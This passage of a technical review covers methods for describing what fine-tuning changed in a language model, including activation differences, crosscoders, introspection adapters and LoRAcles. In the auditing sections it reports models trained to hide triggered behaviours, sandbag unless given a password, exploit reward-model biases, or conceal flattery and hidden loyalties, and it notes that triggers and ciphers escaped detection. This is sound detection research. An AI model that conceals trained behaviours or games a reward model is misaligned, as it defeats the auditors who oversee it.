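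| Taboo word | Teaches the model to hide a word and give hints about it | Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 9B | 6 |
| Subliminal learning | Instils a love of cats through number sequences | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 |

An agent built on GPT-5 received the token lists and the steered answers and had to describe what the fine-tuning was for. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Competing agents could only prompt the models. A grader given the correct answer scored each description from 1 to 5.

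| Agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Readings, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Readings, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| No readings, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

(One model in 33 would be 3%, so the 1% presumably counts separate runs.)

For the false-fact models, a grade of 2 requires only the core topic, while higher grades require the specific claims. One description of a baking model as a fine-tune for technical culinary instruction with scientific vocabulary received a 3. The method therefore identifies the topic reliably, but much less often identifies the specific claims the model learned about it. For the harmful-advice models, the readings alone reliably revealed misaligned data or odd behaviour in three of six cases.

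The readings gave a large advantage with both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Chat, though the exact percentages depend on which model runs the agent. In a single run with GPT-5 Chat, the weaker model, the agent with readings and five prompts reached a grade of 4 on 60% of the test models, twice the rate with GPT-5. The prompting-only agent reached that grade on 6%.

### What the traces show about context

None of the web text was related to baking, cats or finance, and averaging over 10,000 unrelated texts cancels most of what is specific to any one of them. The remaining difference is the activation counterpart of Dang and Ngo's offset, a shift that fine-tuning produces whatever the input text.

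The first few tokens, however, have almost no context, because a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Some models also put the same start marker before every text, so the difference at the marker is necessarily the same for every text. Later positions are therefore a better test of whether the difference holds across contexts. The researchers followed the traces through the first 128 tokens and found that later positions generally carried less information about the topic, though still some.

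They also tested whether the averaged difference affects the model's predictions. Let u be the averaged difference scaled to length 1, and let δ be the difference at one particular token. At every token, they replaced the fine-tuned activation h with

h − (u·δ)u,

which removes the part of that token's difference that lies along the average and leaves everything else. In all three models they tested, this made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse. On ordinary web text, it made the predictions of the Qwen and Llama models better. The trained topic had been interfering with text that had nothing to do with it. In Gemma 3 1B, removing the direction slightly hurt predictions on ordinary text, but so did removing unrelated directions, so the test says little about that model.

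This is good evidence that part of a narrow update acts outside its topic. It doesn't show that the update affects every text equally, because the activation difference and the change in prediction error are both averages. A strong effect on some texts and a weak one on others could give the same results.

The traces also remain when the difference between the models includes all of the chat training. The base models in these experiments were chat models. When the researchers instead compared the fine-tuned models with the original pretrained ones, the traces were weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

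### Overfitting and mixed training data

The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its training loss by representing cakes all the time, because the data includes no other topics on which doing so would raise the loss. The removal experiment fits this explanation, since the direction helps the model on the training data and mostly hurts it on other text.

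If they are right, more varied data should weaken the traces. The researchers kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added increasing amounts of web text. One web text for every ten documents reduced the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With two web texts per document, answers steered with the difference were barely closer to the training data than unsteered answers, though some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

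The extra text can also weaken what the model learns. In Llama 3.2 1B, the one-to-ten ratio reduced the traces to the level of the controls, but it also reduced the model's belief in the false facts, as measured with direct questions and comparisons. Belief fell much less in Qwen and Gemma. Using fewer false-fact documents also weakened both the traces and the belief.

Emergent misalignment was less sensitive to mixing. Adding unrelated chat data to the harmful-advice training weakened the traces, but an agent with the readings still beat the best prompting-only agent. The models remained misaligned, and the topic affected how misaligned they were far more than the mixing did. So the behaviour doesn't require training exclusively on harmful advice.

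Removing the traces without changing the data is harder. The researchers deleted the five averaged directions from the middle-layer activations throughout fine-tuning, so that the models could not use them there. Substantial traces remained in all three models, which apparently learned to represent the topic in other ways.

Most of these test models are LoRA adapters, but the result also holds for full fine-tuning. Three models fully fine-tuned on false facts had slightly stronger traces than their LoRA counterparts. In one of them, the topic was readable from the model's activations without subtracting anything.

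Broader training left weaker traces, and comparing three pretrained models with their chat versions revealed no clear ones. The one apparent exception was a set of Chinese phrases in Qwen3 1.7B, such as "under the circumstance", whose connection with chat training is uncertain. Three image-and-text models, adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images, had faint traces. An agent that saw only the readings described these models better than one that could send 50 prompts. Most of that advantage disappeared when the first agent could also send five prompts, because it often named the right topic and then got sidetracked.

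The constant shift in activations may therefore result more from how test models are built than from fine-tuning in general. The researchers give this warning themselves and recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

### One dictionary for two models

An averaged difference is one vector per position, so it can't separate several changes or show when each one occurs. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a way to do both. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions, called features or latents, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept and is active only on text where that concept matters.

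A crosscoder is an SAE with one dictionary for two models. For each token it computes a list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, and uses the same strengths to reconstruct both activations:

base activation ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

fine-tuned activation ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

Each feature has two directions, b for the base model and c for the fine-tuned model. If b has shrunk to zero and c has not, the feature seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model. Early work interpreted such features as concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

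Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of them are artefacts. To keep few features active, the original crosscoder adds a penalty of f(‖b‖ + ‖c‖) for each feature. The penalty causes two problems:

- **Complete shrinkage.** Suppose the base model has a concept, but weakly. Shortening b reduces the penalty in proportion to b's length, whereas the reconstruction error it causes grows with the square of the missing length. For a small enough contribution, setting b to zero is cheaper, and the concept vanishes from the base model's side of the dictionary.
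- **Latent decoupling.** Suppose both models represent basketball with a direction of length 1, at strength 1. A single shared feature costs 1 + 1 = 2. A feature with b = 0 and another with c = 0 also cost 1 + 1 = 2. Training has no reason to prefer the shared feature, so the dictionary may list a basketball concept "unique" to the fine-tuned model when both models have it.

Their remedy, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and instead limits how many features can be active across a batch of text. Nothing then pushes b to zero, and splitting a shared concept into two features uses up more of that limit than keeping it as one. Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original kind produced 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model, but a direct check showed that most of them also helped to explain the base model's activations.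 Most of the chat-only features from BatchTopK passed the same check.

They also tested whether these features affect behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They used the 3,176 BatchTopK features that leaned most towards the chat model. Over the first nine tokens measured in each reply, the half that leaned most closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 6% for the other half. Over whole replies, however, the part of the activations the dictionary didn't reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference as the part it did reconstruct.

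The features depend on context in ways that an average would hide. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Others respond to false statements by the user or to particular reasons for refusing a request. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the special markers that separate the user's message from the reply. If much of chat training's effect depends on such cues, that would help explain why so little of it appears on the first tokens of random web pages.

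### Crosscoders for narrow fine-tunes

Narrow fine-tuning causes a different problem for crosscoders. It changes few features, and training rewards a crosscoder for reconstructing activations that are almost the same in both models. Features that explain the small difference improve the reconstruction very little and lose their places to shared features that are active more often. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by making the difference a training target of its own. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and add the loss

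‖Δ − (f₁(c₁ − b₁) + f₂(c₂ − b₂) + …)‖²,

where Δ is the activation difference and the sum covers only the reserved features. To make the differences easier to find, they also train on replies that each model wrote to ordinary prompts, and run both models on all of them. The training text includes the fine-tuning data by default, though they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

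Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten models from the same four families, using the three features for each model whose directions differed most in length between the base and fine-tuned models. A test counted as a success if steering with a feature and the texts that most activated it both pointed to the trained behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, compared with six for an earlier crosscoder with designated shared features and about four for ordinary BatchTopK versions.

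Because the method is designed to find differences, it might report some where none exist. To check for this, Kassem and colleagues ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 0.5 means a feature's two directions have equal length, every reserved feature fell between 0.492 and 0.506. But this is an easy test, since identical models have a difference of exactly zero on any text. A harder test would compare two models that differ in some irrelevant way, such as a second round of training on ordinary web pages.

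Compared with the Activation Difference Lens, Delta-Crosscoder gave a grader similarly useful information about false facts and harmful advice, and less about the cat model. The comparison is rough because the two evaluations used different graders, and the agent using the lens could also question the models. The crosscoder's advantage is that it can separate changes. In the harmful-advice models, it found one feature that controlled misaligned answers and another that controlled refusals. In the taboo model, whose hidden word was "gold", one feature made the model more cautious and another made it talk in riddles.

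These features don't act the same way in every context. Steering the baking model made it mention oven temperatures when answering unrelated questions. Steering the cat model had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts, but subtracting the feature stopped the model from mentioning cats when asked for its favourite animal. The bad-medical-advice feature often produced risky financial suggestions instead of medical ones, so "harmful advice" describes it better than "medicine".

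### New features or old ones

A feature that stands out in the fine-tuned model could be a new concept or an old one that the model now uses in more situations. Minder and colleagues say they can't tell which, because a crosscoder gives both models the same feature strengths and so can't record that an old feature now responds to different text.

Kassem and colleagues found some evidence for reuse by adding their features to the base model, which had never seen the fine-tuning data. The base model normally rejects the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but accepted it when steered. The harmful-advice features also made it misaligned. These results fit Hu and colleagues' suggestion that adapters amplify features the model already has. They show that the base model's later layers can already turn these directions into the behaviour, but not that the base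 model ever produces the directions itself. The cat feature was less specific in the base model, making it talk about dogs and dolphins as well as cats.

Prasanth K studied Gemma-2-9B adapters with ranks from 4 to 32, all trained on general instructions, and reached the opposite conclusion. The study trained new SAEs on the activation differences at six layers and compared them with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the base model. Gemma Scope's errors in reconstructing the differences were larger than the differences themselves, so a reconstruction of zero would have been more accurate. The new SAEs had errors of 34% to 65%.

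That gap is weak evidence of new concepts. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained to reconstruct whole activations, and they add a constant to every reconstruction, which is appropriate for activations but not for differences. Their relative error was also greatest at layer 5, where the differences are smallest.

Prasanth K's other main argument is that the new features point in different directions from the old ones. For each new feature, the closest of the 16,384 directions in Gemma Scope had an average cosine of about 0.071. The paper compares this with a chance level of about zero, which is correct for a single random pair but too low for the best match out of 16,384. In this model's 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√3584 ≈ 0.017, and the largest of 16,384 such values is typically about four standard deviations above zero, or 0.067. The new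 features therefore resemble the base model's about as much as random directions would. Likewise, the main subspaces of the two dictionaries are about 74° apart on average, compared with about 77° for random subspaces of that size.

These numbers could come from new concepts, but they could also come from SAEs that had learned little, since a feature that never becomes active usually keeps its random initial direction. Training two SAEs separately on the base model would show how closely dictionaries match when there is nothing new to find, and Prasanth K calls this a priority. The adapters also gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, so there was no change in behaviour to check the new features against.

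## Training the fine-tuned model to describe its own update

With token lists, steering vectors and dictionary features, someone else still has to work out what the fine-tuned model will do. Goel and colleagues have the fine-tuned model explain this itself. They reason that the model already uses whatever its update computes to produce text, so a little extra training might get it to describe the same information. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), trains a second LoRA adapter. Adding this adapter to a fine-tuned model makes the model answer a question about how it differs from the base model. Later papers call this kind of adapter an introspection adapter.

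### One adapter for thousands of fine-tunes

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a question and an answer, such as "What topic have you been trained on?" and "Harry Potter".
2. Use another language model to write replies that make the answer true, and fine-tune the base model on them. Repeat this for thousands of other answers.
3. Freeze all the fine-tuned models and train a single adapter across them, so that adding it to any one of them produces that model's answer.
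4. Add the adapter to a fine-tuned model that played no part in step 3, and ask the question.

Call the fine-tuned models M₁ to Mₙ, their questions and answers qᵢ and yᵢ, and the adapter D. Step 3 minimises

L(D) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢ,ₜ | qᵢ, yᵢ,₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁),

where yᵢ,ₜ is the t-th token of the answer and P is the probability according to Mᵢ with D added. The loss is large when the combined model gives the tokens of the correct answer a low probability. Training changes only D. In these experiments the question is the same for every model, so apart from the correct answer, only the weight update differs from one training example to the next. D can't do better than guess common answers unless it makes the reply depend on the update.

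At each matrix, the combined model adds together the base weights, the update and D's own low-rank matrix. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, adding D to a fine-tuned model is the same as adding the update to an interpreter made of the base model plus D. Unlike Han and colleagues' W2T, the method needs no separate network to take the update as input.

Making thousands of fine-tunes can be cheap. Goel and colleagues made over 40,000, and a hidden-topic fine-tune of Qwen3-4B took 29 seconds on one H100 graphics processor, or about 1.6 cents of rented time.

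### Hidden topics behind a code

The first evaluation uses models like the basketball example. Each of 4,760 rank-1 updates makes the model a fan of one topic, such as Lady Gaga or population genetics, but only when the message opens with that model's three-digit code. When the code is wrong or missing, training penalises any departure from the base model's predictions, with five times the weight on messages that have no code. Ordinary questions should therefore reveal very little about the topic.

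Goel and colleagues trained a rank-16 adapter on 4,660 of the updates and tested it on the other 100. The language model o4-mini graded each answer from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). For example, it gave "Artistic Expression" a 4 when the correct topic was "Art Exhibitions". In the comparison methods, o4-mini guessed the topic from what the fine-tuned model said without the adapter.

| Model | Asked directly | 20 ordinary questions | 20 questions with the code | DIT |
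|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.17 | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.08 | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.17 | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.12 | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

The first column shows that these models' self-reports are nearly useless without training. In the three larger models, DIT did about as well as an interrogator who knew the secret code, even though the adapter never received the code. An agent built on GPT-5.1, which could send 20 messages of its own choosing to both the base and the fine-tuned model, did worse than the 20 fixed questions, and allowing it 100 messages hardly helped. Goel and colleagues think the fixed questions had an advantage because they resembled the fine-tuning questions and so sometimes triggered the behaviour by accident.

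The adapter needs to train on hundreds of weight updates before it works well. On Qwen3-4B, it scored 3.24 with 72 updates, 4.49 with 582 and 4.73 with 1,165. Adding more beyond that made little difference.

The adapter also works on some kinds of update that weren't in its training data. It scored 4.66 when an invisible character at the start of the message replaced the code, and 4.58 when the character could appear anywhere in the message, so it doesn't depend on the wording of the code. It also doesn't depend on the updates having rank 1, since its scores on Qwen3-4B stayed above 4.5 at every rank tested up to 64.

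The adapter scored 4.58 on full fine-tuning updates to Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 on those to Qwen3-4B, where 31% of answers received a 5 and 43% received a 1. The Qwen models had learned the behaviour, since their answers to 20 questions that included the code scored 4.53. A higher-rank adapter helped only slightly. The full fine-tunes also used a learning rate a hundred times lower than the LoRA ones, so they may differ from the training examples in more than rank.

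### Recovering a headline from scattered stories

In the second evaluation, the correct answer is a sentence instead of a topic. Goel and colleagues had a language model write 8,860 news headlines and expand each into 100 stories. They told it to spread the headline's content over the whole story, so that no single sentence looked like the headline. They then trained a rank-8 update on each set of stories, always with the prompt "Please generate a short news story." They used 8,760 of these updates to train the adapter to answer "What news headline have you been trained on?" and tested it on the remaining 100.

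| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 questions about the training data | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| Summary of a story the model writes | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| DIT | 4.22 | 4.56 |

The story-writing method is a strong baseline because it uses the exact prompt from fine-tuning, which an outsider would not normally know. Goel and colleagues attribute its lower score to extra details in the generated stories, some of which end up in the summary.

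DIT also invents details. Its description of a dragon boat race in Vancouver included a crowd of over 10,000, which was not in the headline, but the grader still gave it a 5. Another headline reported that officials had moved money from libraries to road repairs. The adapter's description, in which officials delayed the road repairs after redirecting funds, received a 3. It kept the officials, the roads and the diverted money but got the relation between them wrong. A good average score on this task is therefore weaker evidence that the adapter describes relations correctly than that it identifies the subject matter.

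### No transfer between tasks, and no triggers

Each adapter works only on the kind of update it was trained on. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scores 4.76 on hidden-topic updates but 1.25 on news updates, while the news adapter scores 4.22 on news updates but 1.22 on hidden-topic updates. The low scores are close to those with no adapter, and Gemma3-4B shows the same pattern. Goel and colleagues attribute this limit to the small size and low diversity of the training data. Because of it, someone who wants to use DIT on an unfamiliar model has to know roughly what kind of thing the model learned.

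Adapters also failed when Goel and colleagues trained them, using the same updates, to report each model's three-digit code instead of its topic. They got 0 of 100 right for each of the five models. Random guessing would average 0.5 correct answers in 500 tries, so the result is indistinguishable from chance.

Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may simply be harder than finding a behaviour. They compare this to a short program that outputs "yes" if a scrambled version of its input (a cryptographic hash) matches a stored value, and "no" otherwise. Anyone reading the program can see that "yes" is a possible output, but finding an input that produces it means inverting the hash, which is practically impossible. Similarly, the combined model only needs to set off some version of the behaviour to report the topic, but it would have to run the trigger detector backwards to report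 the code. Goel and colleagues call this explanation somewhat speculative and say that finding triggers may not really be harder.

The analogy exaggerates the difficulty for these models, because there are only a thousand three-digit codes and anyone who knew the format could try them all. But the adapter can't find the right one in a single answer. Another difference between codes and topics may matter as much. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce the topic words in its own replies, but the code appears only in the user's messages, which the model isn't trained to write. Goel and colleagues propose combining introspection with search, which has had some success at finding triggers.

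For the basketball model, then, DIT can supply "basketball" but not the condition.

### More varied behaviours, and training against invented ones

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out to fix the lack of transfer. They used a much larger model (Llama 3.3 70B in most experiments) and a wider range of trained behaviours, and added a second training stage to discourage invented descriptions.

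Shenoy and colleagues' 682 training models fall into eight categories. Some have a harmless quirk, such as bringing up tidal pools in any context, and some show a quirk only after a trigger. Others play a harmful or benign role, follow a crude rule when making choices, or deliberately fail at a subject unless the user gives a password. In one category, only 6–15% of the training examples show the behaviour. In another, harmless distractor quirks hide a harmful one. Shenoy and colleagues also removed explicit mentions of the behaviour from some of the training data, so that the adapter could not simply pick up on them.

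The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Shenoy and colleagues first trained the adapter on 90% of the models, as Goel and colleagues had. They applied it to the other 10%, and a language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 10. They paired descriptions that scored 7 or more with ones that scored at least two points lower. They also paired the true description of each behaviour with descriptions of unrelated behaviours.

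They tested the adapter on four groups of models that differ from anything in its training set:

| Models | What counts as success | With the adapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, 56 models | An agent names the behaviour in one of 10 guesses | 59% | 53% with the next-best tool |
| Reward-model sycophant | Implanted behaviours admitted in 100 answers | 16 of 52 | 2 without the adapter |
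| 9 models that obey harmful requests written in a cipher | The behaviour is among 5 guesses | 57.8% | None given |
| 2 models that hide their abilities | Answers that claim deliberate underperformance | 33.0% | 15.8% on AuditBench models that do not underperform |

The main test is AuditBench, whose models each have one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden loyalty to a country, and have been trained further not to disclose it. The adapter gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. With the best other tool that examines a model's internals, the agent succeeded 44% of the time.

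In the other tests, the adapter missed parts of the behaviour. The reward-model sycophant had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, the scoring system that guides some kinds of training. With the adapter, it described many of the individual tricks but never the aim that connects them. The cipher models, with the adapter, described complying with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues note that the names of the ciphers appeared only in user messages during fine-tuning. The same is true of the codes that DIT failed to recover.

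The results for models that hide their abilities are the hardest to interpret. In the original study, ten detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably, so it is promising that the rate at which they said they hide abilities doubled. But the claims usually copied the format of the training set, in which a model underperforms on some subject unless the user gives a password, and did not match what the models really did. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tunes of Llama 70B as a control, and they warn that the adapter may be responding to an incidental feature that these models share with its training examples.

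Invented descriptions remain a serious problem despite the DPO stage. When a model has none of the behaviours in the training set, the adapter tends to report them anyway, especially on the base model. For one cipher model, the adapter's top guess was that the model discourages people from seeking emergency medical care, which this adapter often invents, and the correct guess came second. The table measures how often the adapter finds a behaviour that is present, so it is little help in judging how far to trust a report on a model that may have no such behaviour.

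The adapter's descriptions also depend on the mix of models it was trained on. On one group of AuditBench models, adding harmless role-play models to the training set cut the rate of correct descriptions from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that training on so many harmless models makes the adapter less likely to report harm. If so, each description partly reflects a learned prior about what fine-tunes are usually like, and an adapter with different training could describe the same update differently.

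Shenoy and colleagues consider model size the most important of the three changes. With fixed training categories and no DPO, the share of correct descriptions on held-out models rose from 37.7% for Qwen3 0.6B to 77.3% for the 14B version. Training on more categories also helped, but mostly on held-out models from the training categories, where the 14B model's score rose from 20.5% to 64.4% as the number of categories grew from one to seven. On AuditBench, its score rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving.

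### Side effects in public fine-tunes

In all of these experiments, researchers trained a chosen behaviour into a model and then asked the model to report it. Fine-tuning can also have unintended effects. For example, a model trained on customer-service conversations might refuse fewer dangerous requests than before. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to report such changes in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*.

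The researchers downloaded 213 adapters from Hugging Face, 121 for Qwen3-14B and 92 for Gemma3-12B. They sent 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories to each fine-tuned model and its base model, and a language model graded the replies from 1 (refuses) to 5 (fully complies). The label for each category depends on how much the fine-tuned model's average grade differs from the base model's. A rise of 0.60 or more is "substantially riskier", a rise between 0.08 and 0.60 is "slightly riskier", and a change smaller than 0.08 in either direction is "largely unchanged". Falls get the matching "safer" labels.

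A few of the 213 models were built as tests, including one that hides a taboo word. Even for these, the label describes a measured change in safety rather than the behaviour the developer trained.

Yoshida and colleagues also redesigned the introspection adapter. At a given matrix, an ordinary introspection adapter produces the output

W₀x + ΔWx + B_D A_D x,

where W₀ is the base matrix and B_D A_D is the introspection adapter's own product of two thin matrices. The adapter's term depends on x alone. The model adds ΔWx to the output, but the introspection adapter at that matrix has no way to process it. The Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA) receives both outputs separately:

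W₀x + B [A₁ N₁(W₀x) ; A₂ N₂(ΔWx)].

N₁ and N₂ rescale their inputs to a standard size, A₁ and A₂ compress them, and B combines the two results. The update now affects the output only through this calculation. When Yoshida and colleagues restored the update's direct contribution, the adapter did worse on new fine-tunes and new categories, and it did much worse when they replaced the two separate inputs with their sum. The design requires ΔWx as a separate quantity, which is readily available when the fine-tune is itself an adapter.

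The training set covered nine categories. Four other categories and some of the fine-tunes were held out, and no uploader had models in both the training and test sets. The table averages accuracy and macro-F1 over both model families and over two versions of the task, one with three labels and one with five. Macro-F1 counts rare labels as much as common ones. The probe is a classifier trained on the fine-tuned model's activations after it has read the question, without an introspection adapter.

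| Test | Always the commonest label | Probe | Ordinary adapter | DAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fine-tunes, familiar categories | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Familiar fine-tunes, new categories | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| New fine-tunes, new categories | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

DAIA beats the ordinary adapter in every row, though the difference in the first row is tiny. In the last row, which is closest to real use, DAIA's advantage over always giving the most common label depends on the model. With three labels to choose from, DAIA was right 56.3% of the time on Qwen, compared with 48.4% for that baseline, and 51.9% on Gemma, compared with 51.0%. The test sets are also small, with only 48 combinations for Qwen (12 new fine-tunes times four new categories) and 36 for Gemma (9 times four).

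Yoshida and colleagues accept that the classification results don't establish a clear practical advantage for introspection, because the probe does about as well. They base their case for introspection on written reports, which a probe can't produce. They trained both kinds of adapter to write 200 to 300 words on how the model's behaviour had changed, and DAIA scored higher than the ordinary adapter in all six combinations of test and model family. GPT-5.6 Luna both wrote the reference reports and graded the answers, so these scores partly measure agreement with its way of summarising.

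### Averaging updates to make more training data

All these methods need many fine-tuned models with known descriptions, and the adapters quickly memorise the ones they are trained on. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, show this with 520 of Shenoy and colleagues' models built on Qwen3-14B. After 300 training steps, the ordinary adapter had been trained on each model about 18 times and its training loss had fallen below 0.01. Its score on AuditBench peaked at about the same point and then declined slightly.

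Their remedy is to create new training models by averaging pairs of existing ones:

ΔW_new = λΔW₁ + (1 − λ)ΔW₂,

with λ between 0 and 1. This requires no further fine-tuning. It relies on an earlier finding that models fine-tuned from the same base can often be averaged to give a model with some of both behaviours. For short answers, such as a topic, the new loss is the same mixture of the two original losses. For longer descriptions, Boëlle and colleagues set λ to one half and have a language model merge the two descriptions into one.

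Averaging helps least where the original method already works. On hidden topics in Gemma 3 1B, it raised the score from 4.73 to 4.76 for rank-1 updates, the kind used in training, and from 4.62 to 4.67 for rank-64 updates. On 90 models trained for language tasks such as translation, it raised the score from 4.64 to 4.87 for the 1B model and from 4.42 to 4.75 for the 4B model. The language-task test is easier than it sounds, because the adapter only has to recognise tasks from its training set, where each task's description is paired with another model trained on different examples of that task.

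On AuditBench, which requires descriptions of new behaviours, averaging raised the share of correct answers by 4.7 percentage points. This is a relative gain of 31%, which implies an increase from about 15% to 20%. The share counts individual answers from a 14B model without DPO, so it isn't comparable with the 59% success rate of Shenoy and colleagues' agent, which had ten guesses. Averaging added only 0.36 points in the hardest group, whose models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and were then preference-trained not to confess it.

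Boëlle and colleagues also tested whether any variation in the updates would help as much. Adding random noise had almost no effect. Multiplying each update by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 raised the 1B model's score on the language tasks to 4.80, most of the way to 4.87. On AuditBench, however, rescaling prevented the late decline but didn't improve on the ordinary adapter's best score. Combining behaviours therefore seems to matter most when the test behaviours are new. But an average of two known behaviours can't contain a third, and Boëlle and colleagues see their method as a supplement to collecting more varied fine-tunes.

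### Weights or activations

Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter mainly interprets the weights or the activations that the weights produce. An ordinary introspection adapter never receives ΔW as an input, so any information it uses about the update must come through the activations. It is unclear whether those activations already contain the answer the adapter gives before the adapter does anything.

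A rank-1 update b aᵀ adds (a·x)b to the output for an input x. If the question about training produces an x with a·x well away from zero, the topic direction b is already present in the activations, and the adapter only has to make it strong enough to affect the reply. If a·x is close to zero, b is absent, but the adapter can still produce it by adding a vector s to the activations in an earlier layer, so that the update adds about (a·s)b. The adapter then works like an artificial trigger, and information that was only in the weights appears in the activations. This second account fits Goel and colleagues' suggestion that the model need only trigger a variant of its hidden behaviour.

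Shenoy and colleagues favour the first account. They found that adding a constant vector at one layer of Qwen3-14B more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions compared with no adapter. A rank-1 adapter at a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter on every layer. They conclude that the model already has the information in a form it can report with little help. But a constant vector could also act as the artificial trigger s, so this result doesn't rule out the second account.

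Their more direct evidence comes from a model that attaches safety warnings to its sentences. They applied the logit lens while this model answered a question about itself, and found words about hazards and protective gear in the middle layers even without the adapter. These words faded before the last layers. With the adapter, they appeared at more positions and lasted through the last layers. This evidence covers one behaviour, which has no trigger. Yoshida and colleagues' probe provides similar evidence for safety changes, since it reads the activations without any introspection adapter and does about as well as one.

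Yoshida and colleagues also swapped activations between pairs of fine-tuned models, one that had become safer and one that had become riskier, to see which parts of the network changed the model's answer of "safer" or "riskier". Swapping the outputs of the base weights in late MLP layers, just before the model answered, had the largest effect. The inputs to those weights already reflect all the update's effects in earlier layers, so the result locates where the model produces its answer more than where the answer originates. Swapping only the update's own outputs had a larger effect in DAIA than in the ordinary adapter, consistent with DAIA's design.

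An experiment by Shenoy and colleagues suggests that descriptions produced with an introspection adapter don't cover only the update. They fine-tuned an AuditBench model into many variants and trained an adapter on those, so the AuditBench behaviour was in the weights that all the variants shared and not in any update. For the two behaviours they tried, 8% to 10% of answers with the adapter still described the behaviour, compared with 22% to 26% when it came from a later fine-tune and none without an adapter. A description may therefore concern something the model could do before the fine-tuning under study.

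For triggered behaviours, a probe could help separate the two accounts. If a classifier could identify the hidden topic from the activations of Goel and colleagues' models as they read the question, with no code and no adapter, the information would already be in the activations. If it failed, the adapter would probably be activating the update. A method called LoRAcles avoids this ambiguity by giving the update directly to the model that has to describe it.

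## Training a separate model to read the update

In *LoRAcles*, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a language model to take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. A LoRAcle is built on the same base model as the adapter and never runs the adapted model, so it can use only the update and the base model's weights.

### Turning directions into input

The model card for one release, *LoRAcle*, gives the procedure for Qwen3-Coder, which has 30 billion parameters and 48 layers:

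1. For seven matrices in each layer, take the SVD of the update and keep the 16 strongest parts.
2. From each part, keep the direction that lies in the residual stream. That is the input direction v for the five matrices that read from the residual stream, and the output direction u for the two that write to it. This gives 16 × 48 × 7 = 5,376 vectors.
3. Write a prompt with 5,376 question marks as placeholders, grouped from the strongest parts to the weakest, followed by a question about the update.
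4. Run the base model on the prompt. Near the start of the network, add one vector to the activation at each question mark, scaled to the same length as that activation.

Training changes only an adapter on the answering model's attention matrices. Because the procedure uses the SVD, it doesn't matter which of the many equivalent A and B factors the file contains. The vectors also lie in the base model's activation space. If fine-tuning mostly amplifies features the base model already has, many of the vectors should resemble directions the base model already uses.

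This format leaves out the update's strength and sign. Step 4 gives every vector a standard length, so an update and a copy one hundredth as strong produce the same input, even though the copy would hardly change the model's behaviour. Without the sign, an adapter that pushes a model towards basketball produces the same input as one that pushes it equally hard away from basketball. The LoRAcle can only predict the direction by assuming that people usually train models towards things.

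The format drops the input directions of the two matrices that write to the residual stream, so any sign of what triggers the behaviour has to come from the other five matrices.

### Documents instead of behaviour labels

Shenoy and colleagues needed hundreds of models with designed behaviours to train their introspection adapter. De Schamphelaere and colleagues instead fit adapters to small sets of ordinary pretraining documents and trained the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents. The documents determine the correct answers, so nobody has to invent a behaviour or measure whether the model learned it.

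The training data published with *LoRAcles* cover about 27,600 adapters, each trained on 1 to 22 web documents. One adapter was trained on a single page of advice on asthma, and its target answer mentions mopping floors instead of sweeping them. Some questions are only about the topic, while others are about details, such as the depth of a flooded cave in the Bahamas. The learning rate and the number of passes over the documents vary across adapters.

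Each adapter takes little compute to make. Those for Qwen3-Coder took 16 training steps each, and training the LoRAcle itself took one pass over about 13,400 adapters on a single graphics processor.

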